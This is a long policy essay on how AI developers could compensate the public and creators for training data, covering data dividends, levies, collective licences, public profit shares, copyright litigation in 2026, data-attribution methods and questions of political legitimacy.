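# Collective compensation for AI training data and the political legitimacy of AI

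## What collective compensation is and what it is supposed to achieve

Collective compensation for AI training data means paying people as a group for the text, images, music and code that developers use to build AI models. Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next word across trillions of words of text. Developers collected most of that text from the open web, asking few of the writers for permission and paying even fewer.

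Since mid-2023 the leading AI developers have signed licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars with news groups and online platforms, according to Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar writing in *ProMarket*. Sag explains that these deals are limited to large companies because a publisher's whole archive is worth something to a developer, but the marginal contribution of any one book or post is approximately zero. Negotiating over a single work would cost more than its price. Collective schemes avoid this problem by replacing millions of small negotiations with one charge and one rule for sharing out the proceeds.

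Supporters of such schemes want to pay people who have so far received nothing. Some also hope that giving the public a share in the gains will lead it to accept the development of advanced AI, and to keep accepting it. A scheme could achieve the first aim without this political one if it paid creators well but left everyone else as hostile to AI as before.

### Four schemes

The main proposals differ in who pays, what the payment is based on, and who receives the money. Three imaginary people help illustrate these differences: a novelist with a publisher, someone who has spent ten years explaining boiler repair on a web forum, and a nurse who has published nothing online or in print.

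| Scheme | Who pays, and on what base | Novelist | Forum user | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data dividend | AI companies, on their use of people's data | Equal share | Equal share | Equal share |
| AI levy | AI providers, usually on revenue | Payment through a collecting society | Probably no cash | No cash |
| Collective licence | Developers who use the works, for a negotiated or regulated fee | A share, often split with the publisher | Nothing, unless some body licenses forum posts | Nothing |
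| Public profit share | AI companies, in equity or profits | Citizen's share, if the fund pays out | Same | Same |

A data dividend is a regular payment to every resident or user, justified by the use of their data. Raghavan and Schneier (2023), in *The AI Dividend*, proposed a fee on any generative AI product from a big technology company that incorporates data from people who did not explicitly assign the rights. In the fuller version on Schneier on Security, also titled *The AI Dividend* (2023), companies would pay a tiny amount per word or pixel of output, and every few months the US Commerce Department would divide the whole fund equally among all residents. A nurse who has published no data would get as much as a novelist, even though the payment is justified by the use of people's data. A novelist in Nairobi whose books are in the same training set would get nothing. A short blog post,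 also titled *The AI Dividend*, objects to this because the internet's public is global but only US residents would be paid.

An obvious way to divide the money is to pay people according to how much their data contributes. *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated a range of design decisions for such payments on well-known datasets and algorithms, and found that seemingly innocuous choices could leave the money severely concentrated in few hands and produce gaps between demographic groups. Equal shares avoid the concentration, but payments then no longer depend on the data each person contributes.

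An AI levy is a compulsory charge on AI providers whose proceeds go to creators or culture. The most detailed recent design is in Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training*, a discussion paper from November 2026. Any company that commercially supplies access to an AI model in the EU would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single fund if the model was trained on publicly available content, regardless of where the training took place. The larger part of the fund would go to creators and rightsholders (whoever owns the copyright, often a publisher or label) through collecting societies, which license works for many owners and share out the fees. Authors and performers would be guaranteed a portion of that money, and nobody could waive the claim. A fixed share of the fund would go to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

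In return for payment, creators such as the novelist would lose part of their current right under EU law to withhold their works from commercial training. Under Open Future's plan, they could withhold only material behind a paywall or similar barrier. The forum user is a creator too, but she would need a collecting society that represents people like her before she could be paid. The nurse would benefit, if at all, from using a better-funded library.

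With a collective licence, a body acting for many rightsholders sells permission to use their works. The types of licence differ mainly in who can refuse. Under a voluntary licence, each rightsholder decides whether to join. An extended collective licence also covers rightsholders who are not members, unless they opt out. Under mandatory collective management, only the collecting society can refuse a developer, not the individual author. Under a statutory licence nobody can refuse, because the law grants the permission and regulates the price. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* lists early voluntary offers from the Swedish music society STIM, the US Copyright Clearance Center and Britain's CLA, and cites a 2025 survey for the EU Council which found that such licensing for AI training "remains rare in the EU". Licences and levies overlap. Open Future's levy has much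 of the effect of a statutory licence, since it also replaces the right to refuse with a right to be paid.

Licensing for AI training already exists for forum posts, but it does not pay the people who write them. Sag points out that Reddit does not own the copyright in its users' posts. Users grant Reddit a broad, non-exclusive right to use their posts, which includes sublicensing them for AI training. Google and OpenAI pay Reddit for access.

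A public profit share is a claim by the state or a public fund on the equity or profits of AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the boldest version in 2026. According to de Boer's *Bernie Sanders New AI Bill Could Give Americans $1,000 Every Year*, companies earning more than $200 million a year from AI would transfer half their equity to a fund of about $7 trillion, which would pay each citizen roughly $1,000 a year. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants every American to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates" (quoted in Saunders, *AIPolitics 20*). The US government already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel (Stanford, *Americans Deserve a Dividend From AI Companies' Riches*). Because the amount owed depends on the company's value, a developer that trained entirely on machine-generated text would owe just as much.

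A proposal's label does not reliably indicate its type. Raghavan and Schneier's "AI dividend" is a fee for using data. Capita's *The New Commons* also calls for an "AI dividend", but there the term means a share of the wealth that AI generates, paid in cash.

### Four grounds for payment

Behind the schemes are different answers to the question of why anyone should pay at all.

The narrowest basis for compensation is copyright, since training involves copying and authors have an exclusive right over copies of their work. Wolters Kluwer's 2023 essay *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* grounds the claim more broadly in human rights law, which protects creators' moral and material interests. It proposes a statutory licence as a compromise between those interests and the freedom to develop AI. On this basis, the novelist has a strong claim, though her publisher may own part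 of it. The forum user owns her posts, so she also has a claim, but it is worth almost nothing, and the nurse has no claim.

The data-as-labour argument, which the technologist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl did much to popularise, holds that people who produce data that improves a model have done work and deserve pay, whether or not the data is original enough for copyright. On this view, ten years of boiler advice deserves as much pay as a novel, or more. The Institute for the Future of Work's *US politics is busy debating public AI ownership* (2026) argues that each time employees use an AI tool at work, they generate a record of what they do, in what order and with what judgments, and that standard software contracts often leave the supplier free to train on it. The data-as-labour argument may therefore also cover a nurse who writes up her shifts with such a tool, since she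 supplies training data without publishing anything. Her employer might want the money as well. A consumer goods multinational told the institute that handing over comparable data from its supply chain was an "existential threat" to its business.

On another view, nobody could correctly work out what each individual is owed, because AI is a product of shared human knowledge. According to *Democratising AI* (2023), generative AI unlocks value in training data "produced through centuries of human effort". Most of the people who made that effort are dead. On this view, everybody should be paid, and sharing profits is a way to acknowledge a common inheritance. Sanders argues this way for his fund. The weakness is that the argument supports paying all of humanity, while his bill pays only American citizens. The Institute for the Future of Work adds that Britain could not copy the plan, because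 it has no comparable AI companies to tax.

Displacement gives people a different sort of claim, based on what they lose rather than what they contributed. Saunders reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed a tax on the electricity that data centres use and a wealth tax on AI billionaires to fund payments to displaced workers. A dispatcher who never wrote anything online would qualify if she lost her job to software. The novelist would qualify if AI-written fiction ruined her sales. The nurse would get nothing while hospitals still needed nurses, however much of her know-how had gone into a model.

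These grounds conflict in practice because money is finite and each ground calls for paying different people. Somebody persuaded by copyright will think the nurse's dividend goes to the wrong person, while somebody persuaded by shared knowledge may see the novelist's royalty as a private charge for using a common inheritance. Even a scheme based on the ground that surveys show to be most popular will look unjust to people who hold another. Raghavan and Schneier's dividend draws on two of the grounds. It is justified as payment for data ("you are owed profits for your data"), but it is paid in equal shares, which make better sense for a common inheritance.

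### What the law requires in late 2026

Of the four grounds, copyright is the one that courts are now hearing, and it is unsettled on both sides of the Atlantic.

American developers rely on fair use, a doctrine that lets courts excuse unlicensed copying after weighing its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California issued limited rulings in developers' favor. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). Anthropic later settled with the authors over the pirated books. Meta won *Kadrey v. Meta*, but the judge warned that such copying would often be illegal. Both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge (EconoTimes, *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings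 to Case Records*). The US Copyright Office had concluded in May 2025 that some training would count as fair use and some would not.

A federal appeals court then ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search engine to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' database. ROSS's contractors had used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes, short editorial summaries of points of law, to write the training material. On 29 September 2026 Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, held for the Third Circuit that this was not fair use because ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. It is unclear how far the ruling extends to chatbots. ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing judgments, and the court stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but copyright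 lawyers expect an early test of its reasoning in pending suits, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In October a California judge hearing a case over song lyrics seemed open to the developer's side, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. On 5 November Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, still described the question of fair use in AI training as unsettled in US courts.

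In the EU, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive permits copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder opts out. Text and data mining means any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. According to Wolters Kluwer, the opt-out works badly because no standard machine-readable format exists, many web crawlers seem to ignore the signals, and courts in Germany, the Netherlands and Hungary disagree about what counts as a valid opt-out. Even if the opt-out worked perfectly, the novelist would not be paid, because she could only keep her book out or let developers use it for nothing.

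The EU's highest court has its first case on generative AI, which a Hungarian web publisher brought against Google. On 3 November 2026 the court's Advocate General, an adviser whose opinion does not bind the judges, said that as a general rule Article 4 covers the training of generative models. In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) called his views on this question partly provisional and advised the court not to rule on it, because nothing showed that Google had trained on this publisher's articles. He was stricter about chatbots that fetch a news article live and repeat its wording. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press summary, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), that may infringe a publisher's rights if, for example, the answer reuses the article so recognisably that the reader does not need the original.

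If the judges agree with him, European creators will have to rely on legislators for compensation. In March 2026 the European Parliament called the present framework insufficient and asked for fair remuneration, as the European Commission (2026) acknowledged in its reply. The Commission may propose a targeted law in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026). Governments are pressing it to do so. Germany and ten other countries asked for new legislation on 17 November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026). Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported on 3 December that thirteen countries wanted rules requiring AI companies to pay creators.

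A compulsory scheme would face a particular obstacle in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation and do not unreasonably prejudice its author. According to Wolters Kluwer, a statutory licence narrow enough to meet these conditions would probably give developers too little certainty, while one broad enough to be useful would struggle to meet them. But exceptions for private copying also affect enormous numbers of works and have survived, so a useful licence may be easier to reconcile with Berne than this suggests, depending largely on how it is drafted.

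Szpunar himself wrote that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction" of AI's wider consequences. The three imaginary people illustrate his point. If rightsholders won every pending case, the novelist's bargaining position would improve considerably, the forum user's would barely change, and the nurse's would not change at all.

### Political legitimacy

Even if a court establishes that training is lawful, the public may not accept it. Political legitimacy is the public's acceptance that those who make a decision are entitled to make it, even among people who dislike the result. The usual example is an election, where the losing side thinks the country chose badly but still obeys the new government's laws.

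At least two decisions about AI need this kind of acceptance. One is to train on people's work without asking them. The other, far larger, is to keep building more capable systems, which companies do and governments permit. Paying for training data addresses the first. Anyone who expects it to produce consent to the second has to explain why goodwill over the payment would extend to advanced AI, which is not obvious. The nurse might think her dividend fair and still believe that nobody gave a handful of companies the right to build such machines.

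Legitimacy differs from popularity. People can enjoy a chatbot every day and still deny that its maker was entitled to their writing. They can also accept that parliament was entitled to impose a tax they detest. Legitimacy is harder to tell apart from acquiescence, because in both cases there may be no protests or boycotts. But people who merely acquiesce are putting up with something they see no way of stopping, so they will resist if they get an easy way to do it, such as a referendum or a candidate who promises a ban.

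Individual consent is different from legitimacy. A forum user consents, in the contractual sense, when she accepts terms that let the platform sublicense her posts, but she may not have read them and may be furious. A statutory licence lets a novelist's work be used without her consent, yet she might accept it as legitimate because a legislature she helped to elect passed it after hearing from writers. Every compulsory scheme replaces personal permission with a collective decision, and some authors will never accept that. Wolters Kluwer similarly suggests that taking away all power to refuse objectionable uses may be disproportionate at any price.

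In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the EU, distinguished legitimacy by participation (input), where a decision reflects what citizens want, from legitimacy by results (output), where it solves their problems. In 2013, Vivien Schmidt added throughput, or roughly fair procedure, which depends on whether the process is open, accountable, competent and free of corruption. Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and strong participation can partly make up for poor results. In her view, fair procedure can't make up for a lack of either, but a secretive or corrupt process discredits both.

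Compensation by itself earns legitimacy through results, by giving people a share of the gains from AI. That share is worth having, but it ties acceptance to the size of the payment. A scheme can also earn legitimacy through procedure, if people can see how the money moves, or lose it if a collecting society divides the fund by a formula no member understands. Participation is the hardest to provide. Open Future wrote its levy proposal for a Commission consultation and developed it with a range of stakeholders, including the AI companies Mistral and Black Forest Labs. Publishers and collecting societies know how to take part in consultations. Forum users and nurses have no body that represents them as suppliers of training data, so their views on a levy are likely to go unheard even when the consultation is open to all.

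### From payment to consent

Durable public consent means that people continue to accept AI development through bad news, a change of government and a fall in the payments. Compensation can produce it only if six things happen in sequence.

1. The scheme raises money. A voluntary licence raises little from a developer who expects to win on fair use.
2. The money reaches people. Sag notes that no reliable method can yet trace which works shaped a model's output, so a collecting society for AI would have little choice but to divide its pot equally among everyone with a claim. A pot of $1 billion and 100 million claimants makes $10 each before costs. He thinks such a body would work more like a tax than a licence.
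3. People notice the payment and know its source. A deposit marked "AI dividend" passes easily. A levy-funded grant to the local archive probably does not.
4. They judge it fair, which depends on the ground they hold and on what they think their neighbours deserve.
5. Their acceptance of AI rises. It could fall instead, if they take the payment for hush money, or for an admission that the companies had taken something.
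6. The effect lasts, after the novelty has worn off and through the first bad year.

A chain of six steps can easily fail even when each step looks likely to hold. If each had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all six would hold about one time in four (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The 80% figure is only an illustration, and the weak step will differ between schemes. Equal payments to all residents reach many people and are easy to notice, but they invite argument about fairness. Creators may think levies and licences are fair, but most of the population never hears of them.

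Writers, musicians and journalists are few, but they have audiences and have been among the loudest critics of AI training. A levy that satisfied them might quieten the public argument even if the nurse received nothing. The result might be only acquiescence, but that could last longer than goodwill because of what political scientists call policy feedback, in which an existing policy creates groups that defend or attack it. A collecting society that gets part of its income from a percentage of AI revenue has a reason to want that revenue to grow.

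## Data dividends: paying every person for their data

The idea of a data dividend grew out of an argument about wages. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Jaron Lanier attacked an online culture in which people get free services and give up their data without pay. Glen Weyl and the law professor Eric Posner developed the argument in *Radical Markets* (2018). That same year, Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, including Lanier and Weyl, turned it into an economic programme in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* They argued that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of browsing and posting that belongs to whoever collects it. If companies treated data as labour, they would pay the people who supply it, who would then have a reason to supply more and better data.

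The programme's proponents blamed the lack of pay partly on monopsony, the power of a buyer with few rivals. Experiments on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had found that the supply of work responds weakly to pay, so a buyer can cut rates and lose few workers. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hoped that competition between technology companies, new labour laws and "data labor unions" would counter this power. A union that controlled access to its members' data could strike by cutting off a platform's access.

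They wanted a data worker's pay to depend on what her data was worth, not to be the same for everyone. They thought new techniques for estimating the effect of each data point were a promising way to set it. They saw universal basic income as the consolation prize in a world that treats data as capital, which was the view they opposed.

Politicians adopted the claim that people are owed something for their data, but not the idea of paying them a wage. In February 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said that consumers should "share in the wealth that is created from their data", as Fortune (2019) reported, and asked his staff to design a data dividend. KQED noted that he did not say whether he meant a tax on technology companies, a refund to their customers or something else. By 2026 James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, was using the same claim to support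 a public profit share, though he described the payments as royalties. He told a rally that if companies were going to use "our collective intellectual property, then we want our royalty checks", according to Knight (2026), in *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*.

### The AI Dividend and its arithmetic

Raghavan and Schneier's 2023 AI Dividend is still the clearest design that ties the payment to the use of data. It is modelled on Alaska's oil dividend. A company would owe $0.001 for each word its model generates in the United States. American organisations with more than $10 million in annual revenue would have to pay, even for output they give away, and so would foreign organisations of any size. Companies would pay monthly into a fund that is shared out equally, and distributing the money could cost at most 1% of the payments. Raghavan and Schneier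 want the first payment to go out as a paper cheque so that people notice it.

In return, companies would receive a compulsory licence to train on public data. The value of that licence is unclear because, according to the essay on Schneier on Security, it would not override ordinary copyright law. If courts decide that training is fair use, companies would be paying for permission they already have. If not, the novelist could presumably still sue a company that had paid in full.

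The essay promises "a couple hundred dollars" a year per person. Paying $200 to each of 340 million residents would cost $68 billion. At a tenth of a cent per word, raising that much would take 68 trillion generated words a year, or about 550 a day per resident. That volume is not absurd, but the price per word is a problem.

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The fee on a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, is therefore $750. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra and 50 cents for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs $10, according to OpenAI's rate card for business customers, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists that model at $40.

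| Model | Output price per million tokens | Price with the fee | Fee as a multiple of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $800 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $790 | 19 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $10 | $760 | 75 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $750.50 | 1,500 |

Raghavan and Schneier argued that even a fee of 100 times the cost of generating text with ChatGPT would leave it affordable for most uses. That is reasonable for text that people read, since a 300-word answer would carry a fee of 30 cents, which a lawyer or a student with a deadline would pay. But much of what models now write goes into software or long reasoning that nobody reads. A programming job that takes ten million tokens of output from GPT-6.2 Sol costs $100 today and would cost $7,600 with the fee. Most customers would give up on such jobs or look for a supplier below the revenue threshold, so the fee would not be collected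 on 68 trillion words.

The flat fee would also nearly erase the price difference between cheap and expensive models. Luna costs a hundredth as much as Astra. With the fee, it would cost 94% as much, and hardly anyone would have a reason to choose it.

A fee that the market could bear would pay very little at the same volume. One dollar per million tokens would add 10% to the price of GPT-6.2 Sol and triple the price of Luna. On 68 trillion words, it would raise about $91 million, or 27 cents per resident. For each person to receive $200 at that rate, Americans would have to generate 150 million words each. Agents may one day write that much on their behalf, but the promise of a couple of hundred dollars depends on a fee many times larger than the price of the tokens it taxes. A percentage of revenue, the usual base for an AI levy, would at least rise and fall with prices.

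Even at the original rate, the average resident might not gain the full $200. If companies passed the whole fee on to American users, she would pay $200 in higher prices, directly or through the businesses she buys from, and get $200 back. Heavy users would subsidise light ones. The nurse might well come out ahead, but mainly because she uses less AI than a software company does, rather than because she supplies data.

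### Why not pay people by contribution?

Equal shares disappoint people who support data dividends because they see data as labour. Schneier on Security argues for equal shares because working out who contributed to which words would be difficult and invasive, and because paying by volume would reward people for producing "endless drivel".

The first difficulty is deciding what counts as a contribution. The obvious test is to remove one person's data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it gets, but this gives no credit for data that someone else also holds. Suppose that A and B hold the same text, which is worth 6 to a developer, and C holds a different text worth 4, so that all three together are worth 10. Without C the total falls to 6, so C's contribution is 4. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, because the other holds the same text. The test therefore assigns A and B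 zero each and leaves 6 of the 10 units unassigned.

Economists have a standard remedy, the Shapley value. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time in random order. Each receives the value that she adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the formula for data sources:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr]$$

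Here *n* is the number of sources in the full set *D*, *S* is any group of sources that does not include source *i*, and *V* is the value of a model trained on a group. The bracketed term is the value *i* adds to the group. The fraction is the probability that the sources arriving before *i* are exactly those in *S*.

A can join four possible groups. A adds 6 to the empty group (probability 1/3), nothing to B alone (1/6), 6 to C alone (1/6) and nothing to B and C together (1/3), so A's share is 2 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 3. The same calculation gives B 3 and C 4, for a total of 10. The Shapley value is the only rule that distributes the whole value, gives equal contributors equal shares, gives nothing to those who add nothing, and adds up consistently across tasks.

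The rule is still open to abuse. If A registers the same text again under a second name, there are three claimants and each receives 2. A then collects 4 and B drops to 2, though A has produced nothing new. The formula also doesn't account for who wrote the text, so B gets half even if B runs a spam site that copied A's boiler advice.

An exact answer also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the value of every possible group of sources, and n sources make 2ⁿ groups. Three sources make eight groups, and thirty make more than a billion, each of which would need its own trained model. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* samples 64 random orders of the sources and uses a small stand-in model, which is workable for a modest number of datasets but would not be for every person who has posted on the web.

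At least one company is already trying such payments where the number of sources is small. *Compensation Design* (2026) describes Index, a product from the start-up Parallel, which builds a search engine for AI agents. Index pays publishers and independent writers when an agent uses their work, based on an estimate of each source's Shapley value. An agent answering a question consults a limited set of pages, and the company can see which ones, whereas training mixes billions of pages into one set of parameters, the internal numbers that determine how a model behaves.

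### How well attribution works

For training data, researchers rely on attribution methods that estimate what each document did without training the model again. The best-known family uses influence functions:

$$\tau(d,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(d)$$

*L* is the model's error on a training document *d* or an answer *q*. Each gradient (∇) is the direction in which changing the parameters would alter that error fastest, and *H* corrects for the curvature of the error around the trained model. A document scores highly if learning it pushed the model in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

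Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested several such methods on a model with 4 billion parameters. They taught it invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. When one document stated a fact, a method called TRAK recovered about 90% of the true sources. When 50 differently worded documents stated it, TRAK recovered less than 10%. The recovery rate of another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. Keyword search did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

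The same thing happens in a real model as in the toy case. Most facts on the web have more than one source, and a forum user's advice on a leaking valve probably resembles advice on many other pages.

Yu and colleagues also found a partial fix. In the standard calculation, each word's signal shrinks as the model becomes more confident of that word, and at 99% confidence only a hundredth of it is left. So the better a model has learned a fact, the harder it is to trace where it learned it. Removing that factor, and counting only the few words in each document that matter most, raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points. Such a large gain from a simple change suggests that we can't use today's failure rates to predict what will be possible in five years.

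Lanier is still working on the problem at Microsoft. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 fake encyclopaedia articles, trained nine models of up to 8 billion parameters on them, and asked questions that only those articles could answer. Their best method put a true source among its top ten candidates for 52.2% of answers, compared with 37.3% for the best conventional search. The test was hard, because many of the questions were deliberately disguised. Still, a payment office using that method on a library of a few thousand articles would leave the right one out of its top ten nearly half the time. The test was also limited to finding the sources of facts, whereas a novelist's contribution to a model is more likely to be a way of building a scene, which nobody can look up.

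Other studies show similar limits. Jiao (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared attribution methods across three practical tasks and found that none was best at all three. *GRASP* (2026) predicts the effect of removing whole groups of documents, which is more useful for a collective scheme, but it was validated mainly on a model with 50 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. *Under the Influence* (2026) also used small models and leaves open whether its results hold for larger ones. Checking the estimates by retraining also takes a lot of computation. It took about 5,700 hours of GPU time for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, so creators who disputed their royalties could hardly demand the same check.

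Better attribution might matter less than its supporters think. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026) compares equal shares with shares weighted by quality, in an economic model of two creators. Weighting moves money from the weaker creator to the stronger one without changing their combined payoff, the platform's profit or the overall outcome. If that holds more widely, attribution mostly settles who deserves what. Fairness is still a good reason to want attribution, but individual royalties that nobody can check are a poor way to earn trust.

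### A tax that companies can argue down

Nick Vincent, the computer scientist who led the 2019 simulations of data dividends, drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty and in June 2026 proposed what he calls a presumptive commons-rent tax. The commons here means Wikipedia, public web pages, open-source code, forum posts and the traces people leave as they use services. Rent is profit beyond what a company needs to stay in business. Unless the company showed otherwise, the tax authority would presume that a fixed share of the rent from any highly capable AI system comes from the commons.

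In Vincent's example, a company's AI system earns $10 billion a year in rent. If the presumed share is 50%, a placeholder that matches the stake in Sanders's bill, the company owes tax on $5 billion. If it can show that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or similarly governed sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. If it can show this for all of the data, it owes almost nothing.

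To claim the reduction, a company would list its datasets and say how it acquired each one, with proof such as a licence. It would document how much it used each dataset in training. It would also run experiments that leave a dataset out or change its proportion, to show which abilities depend on it. Independent auditors would review the evidence, and the tax authority would set the rules. Companies with more capable systems would face a higher presumption and so would need to explain more.

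This avoids much of the attribution problem. Nobody has to trace a sentence to a person, because the evidence concerns whole datasets, and the company pays when the evidence is inconclusive. It also softens the AI Dividend's all-or-nothing rule, under which a company would owe the full fee for a model trained 99% on licensed text and 1% on forum posts.

The proposal's weak point is its reliance on rent, because a developer that spends all its income on building the next model may report no rent for years, however capable its systems are. Vincent also leaves the tax rate open. At 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration, his example would yield $500 million after the reduction, or about $1.50 per American. He accepts that measuring capability would become critical, that companies might capture the auditors, and that capability could one day stop being a good guide to how much human data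 a system depends on. To stop companies from avoiding their obligations by passing public text through another model, he wants machine-generated data to inherit the obligations of the data it was derived from.

A developer could cut its tax bill by signing more licences, but licences mostly pay intermediaries. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) examined 24 major data deals and found that only seven paid the people who had created the data. The other seventeen include Google's deal with Reddit, worth $60 million a year. Unless the auditors refused to count such a deal, signing it would move money from a public fund to a platform. Vincent wants healthy markets in which creators bargain collectively, but those markets would have to exist before the tax break did. Otherwise, the tax break would reward the deals that supporters of data dividends complain about.

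### Small cheques, privacy and people abroad

The most common complaint about data dividends is that the payments are too small to matter, and often they are. Google's $60 million, shared among all Americans, would come to 18 cents each. Individual licences can pay much more. According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, HarperCollins offered $5,000 per book, split equally between author and publisher, but few people have written a book.

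Defenders can answer that data worth little per person can still be worth a lot in total. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues argued that the returns to data may fall only slowly, because harder tasks become possible only with a great deal of it. In earlier work, Vincent proposed spending the money on public goods, since a sum too small to divide can still pay for something. That is sensible, but a grant to a library doesn't pay individuals for their data. People who have heard that companies owe them for their data may well take 27 cents as an insult, and they would be angrier than if nobody had promised them anything.

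When Newsom made his speech, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a privacy campaign group, said it hoped he did not mean paying people for their personal information. It argued that such payments would discourage everyone from exercising their basic right to privacy and would divide the public into privacy "haves" and "have-nots", because poorer people would be the first to sell. Verb, a marketplace described in International Business Times' *A New Startup Wants To Pay People For Their Personal Data* (2026), arranges the kind of payment EFF opposed. Its users choose which data to sell to companies, including AI developers, and name a price.

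An equal dividend mostly avoids this objection, because nobody earns more by disclosing more. Contribution-based pay is more vulnerable to it, because someone would have to keep records of who wrote what, including what people wrote anonymously. But some people want control over their data rather than money, and they can't decline the AI Dividend in exchange for having their posts left out of training. EFF preferred a stronger privacy law to a dividend.

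The hardest objection to answer concerns people outside the United States. The blog post that raised it argues that the charge should apply where companies scrape the data, not where people use the AI. Schneier on Security replies that other countries can run their own versions, as they do with value-added tax. Each government would then charge for the AI used within its borders and pay its own residents.

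That would pay the novelist in Nairobi something, but the amount would depend on how much Kenyans use AI, not on how much Kenyan writers had contributed. If each Kenyan generated 10,000 words a year and each American 200,000, the same fee would pay each Kenyan $10 and each American $200. Raghavan and Schneier add that American data is the most valuable in models used in America. That may be true on average, since a model that answers American questions needs American facts. But it is hard to reconcile with their statement that it is "impossible to determine whose data and creative work is most important", which would also make it impossible to tell whether foreign data matters less.

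Vincent would prefer a single global fund but thinks a federation is more realistic, with national or regional funds collecting the tax and treaties committing part of it to global public goods. No such treaty exists, and a politician who has promised voters royalty cheques would have trouble explaining why part of the money was going abroad.

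## Levies on AI providers

A levy on AI providers would pay far fewer people than a data dividend. In November 2026, Germany's government proposed to the European Commission an EU-wide levy that AI providers would pay when their systems generate text, music or video that competes with human work (Cornelißen, 2026, *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*). The government has not published its paper. It has yet to say how it would calculate the fee, or who would decide whether an output competes with a human work (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*).

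Most of the ideas in this debate come from four proposals. Martin Senftleben, a law professor in Amsterdam, first suggested a charge on AI output in 2023, and *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative* (Senftleben 2026) gives the latest version. *KI-Nutzung und Kreative* (Drexl 2025), by Josef Drexl, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, outlines a payment to authors that does not depend on anyone having used their work. In the *Financial Times* in March 2026, Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI developer Mistral, called for a levy on European revenue. Open Future's plan followed in November.

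| Proposal | What triggers the charge | What determines the amount | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senftleben | Literary or artistic AI output | Tariffs on output | Authors and other rightsholders |
| Drexl | Making AI output possible in the country | Turnover of AI providers and commercial operators | Authors only |
| Mistral | Placing a model on the European market | European revenue | A European cultural fund |
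| Open Future | Selling access to a model in the EU | EU revenue from that access | Creators and rightsholders, plus libraries and similar institutions |

All four proposals would also give developers more freedom to train on people's work without permission, though Senftleben describes versions that would not. That freedom is the most valuable thing developers would get in return for paying the levy, and it is the main reason many creators object.

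### Charging for training, output or sales

Training seems the natural point to charge AI providers, because that is when the copying happens. *Elaborating a Human Rights Friendly Copyright Framework For Generative AI* (2024) argues that training on protected works should give human creators a legal right to payment, particularly when the AI system has a commercial purpose.

Copyright is territorial, so each country's law covers only copying within its borders. A developer that copies a French novel in a Virginia data centre is subject to American law for that copying, even if it sells the finished model in France. Senftleben points to *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a British case that raised the question of whether the training had happened in Europe. He warns that European claims over training in the United States or China may fail from the outset. A training levy could therefore fall mainly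 on companies that train in Europe, such as Mistral, and give them a reason to train elsewhere.

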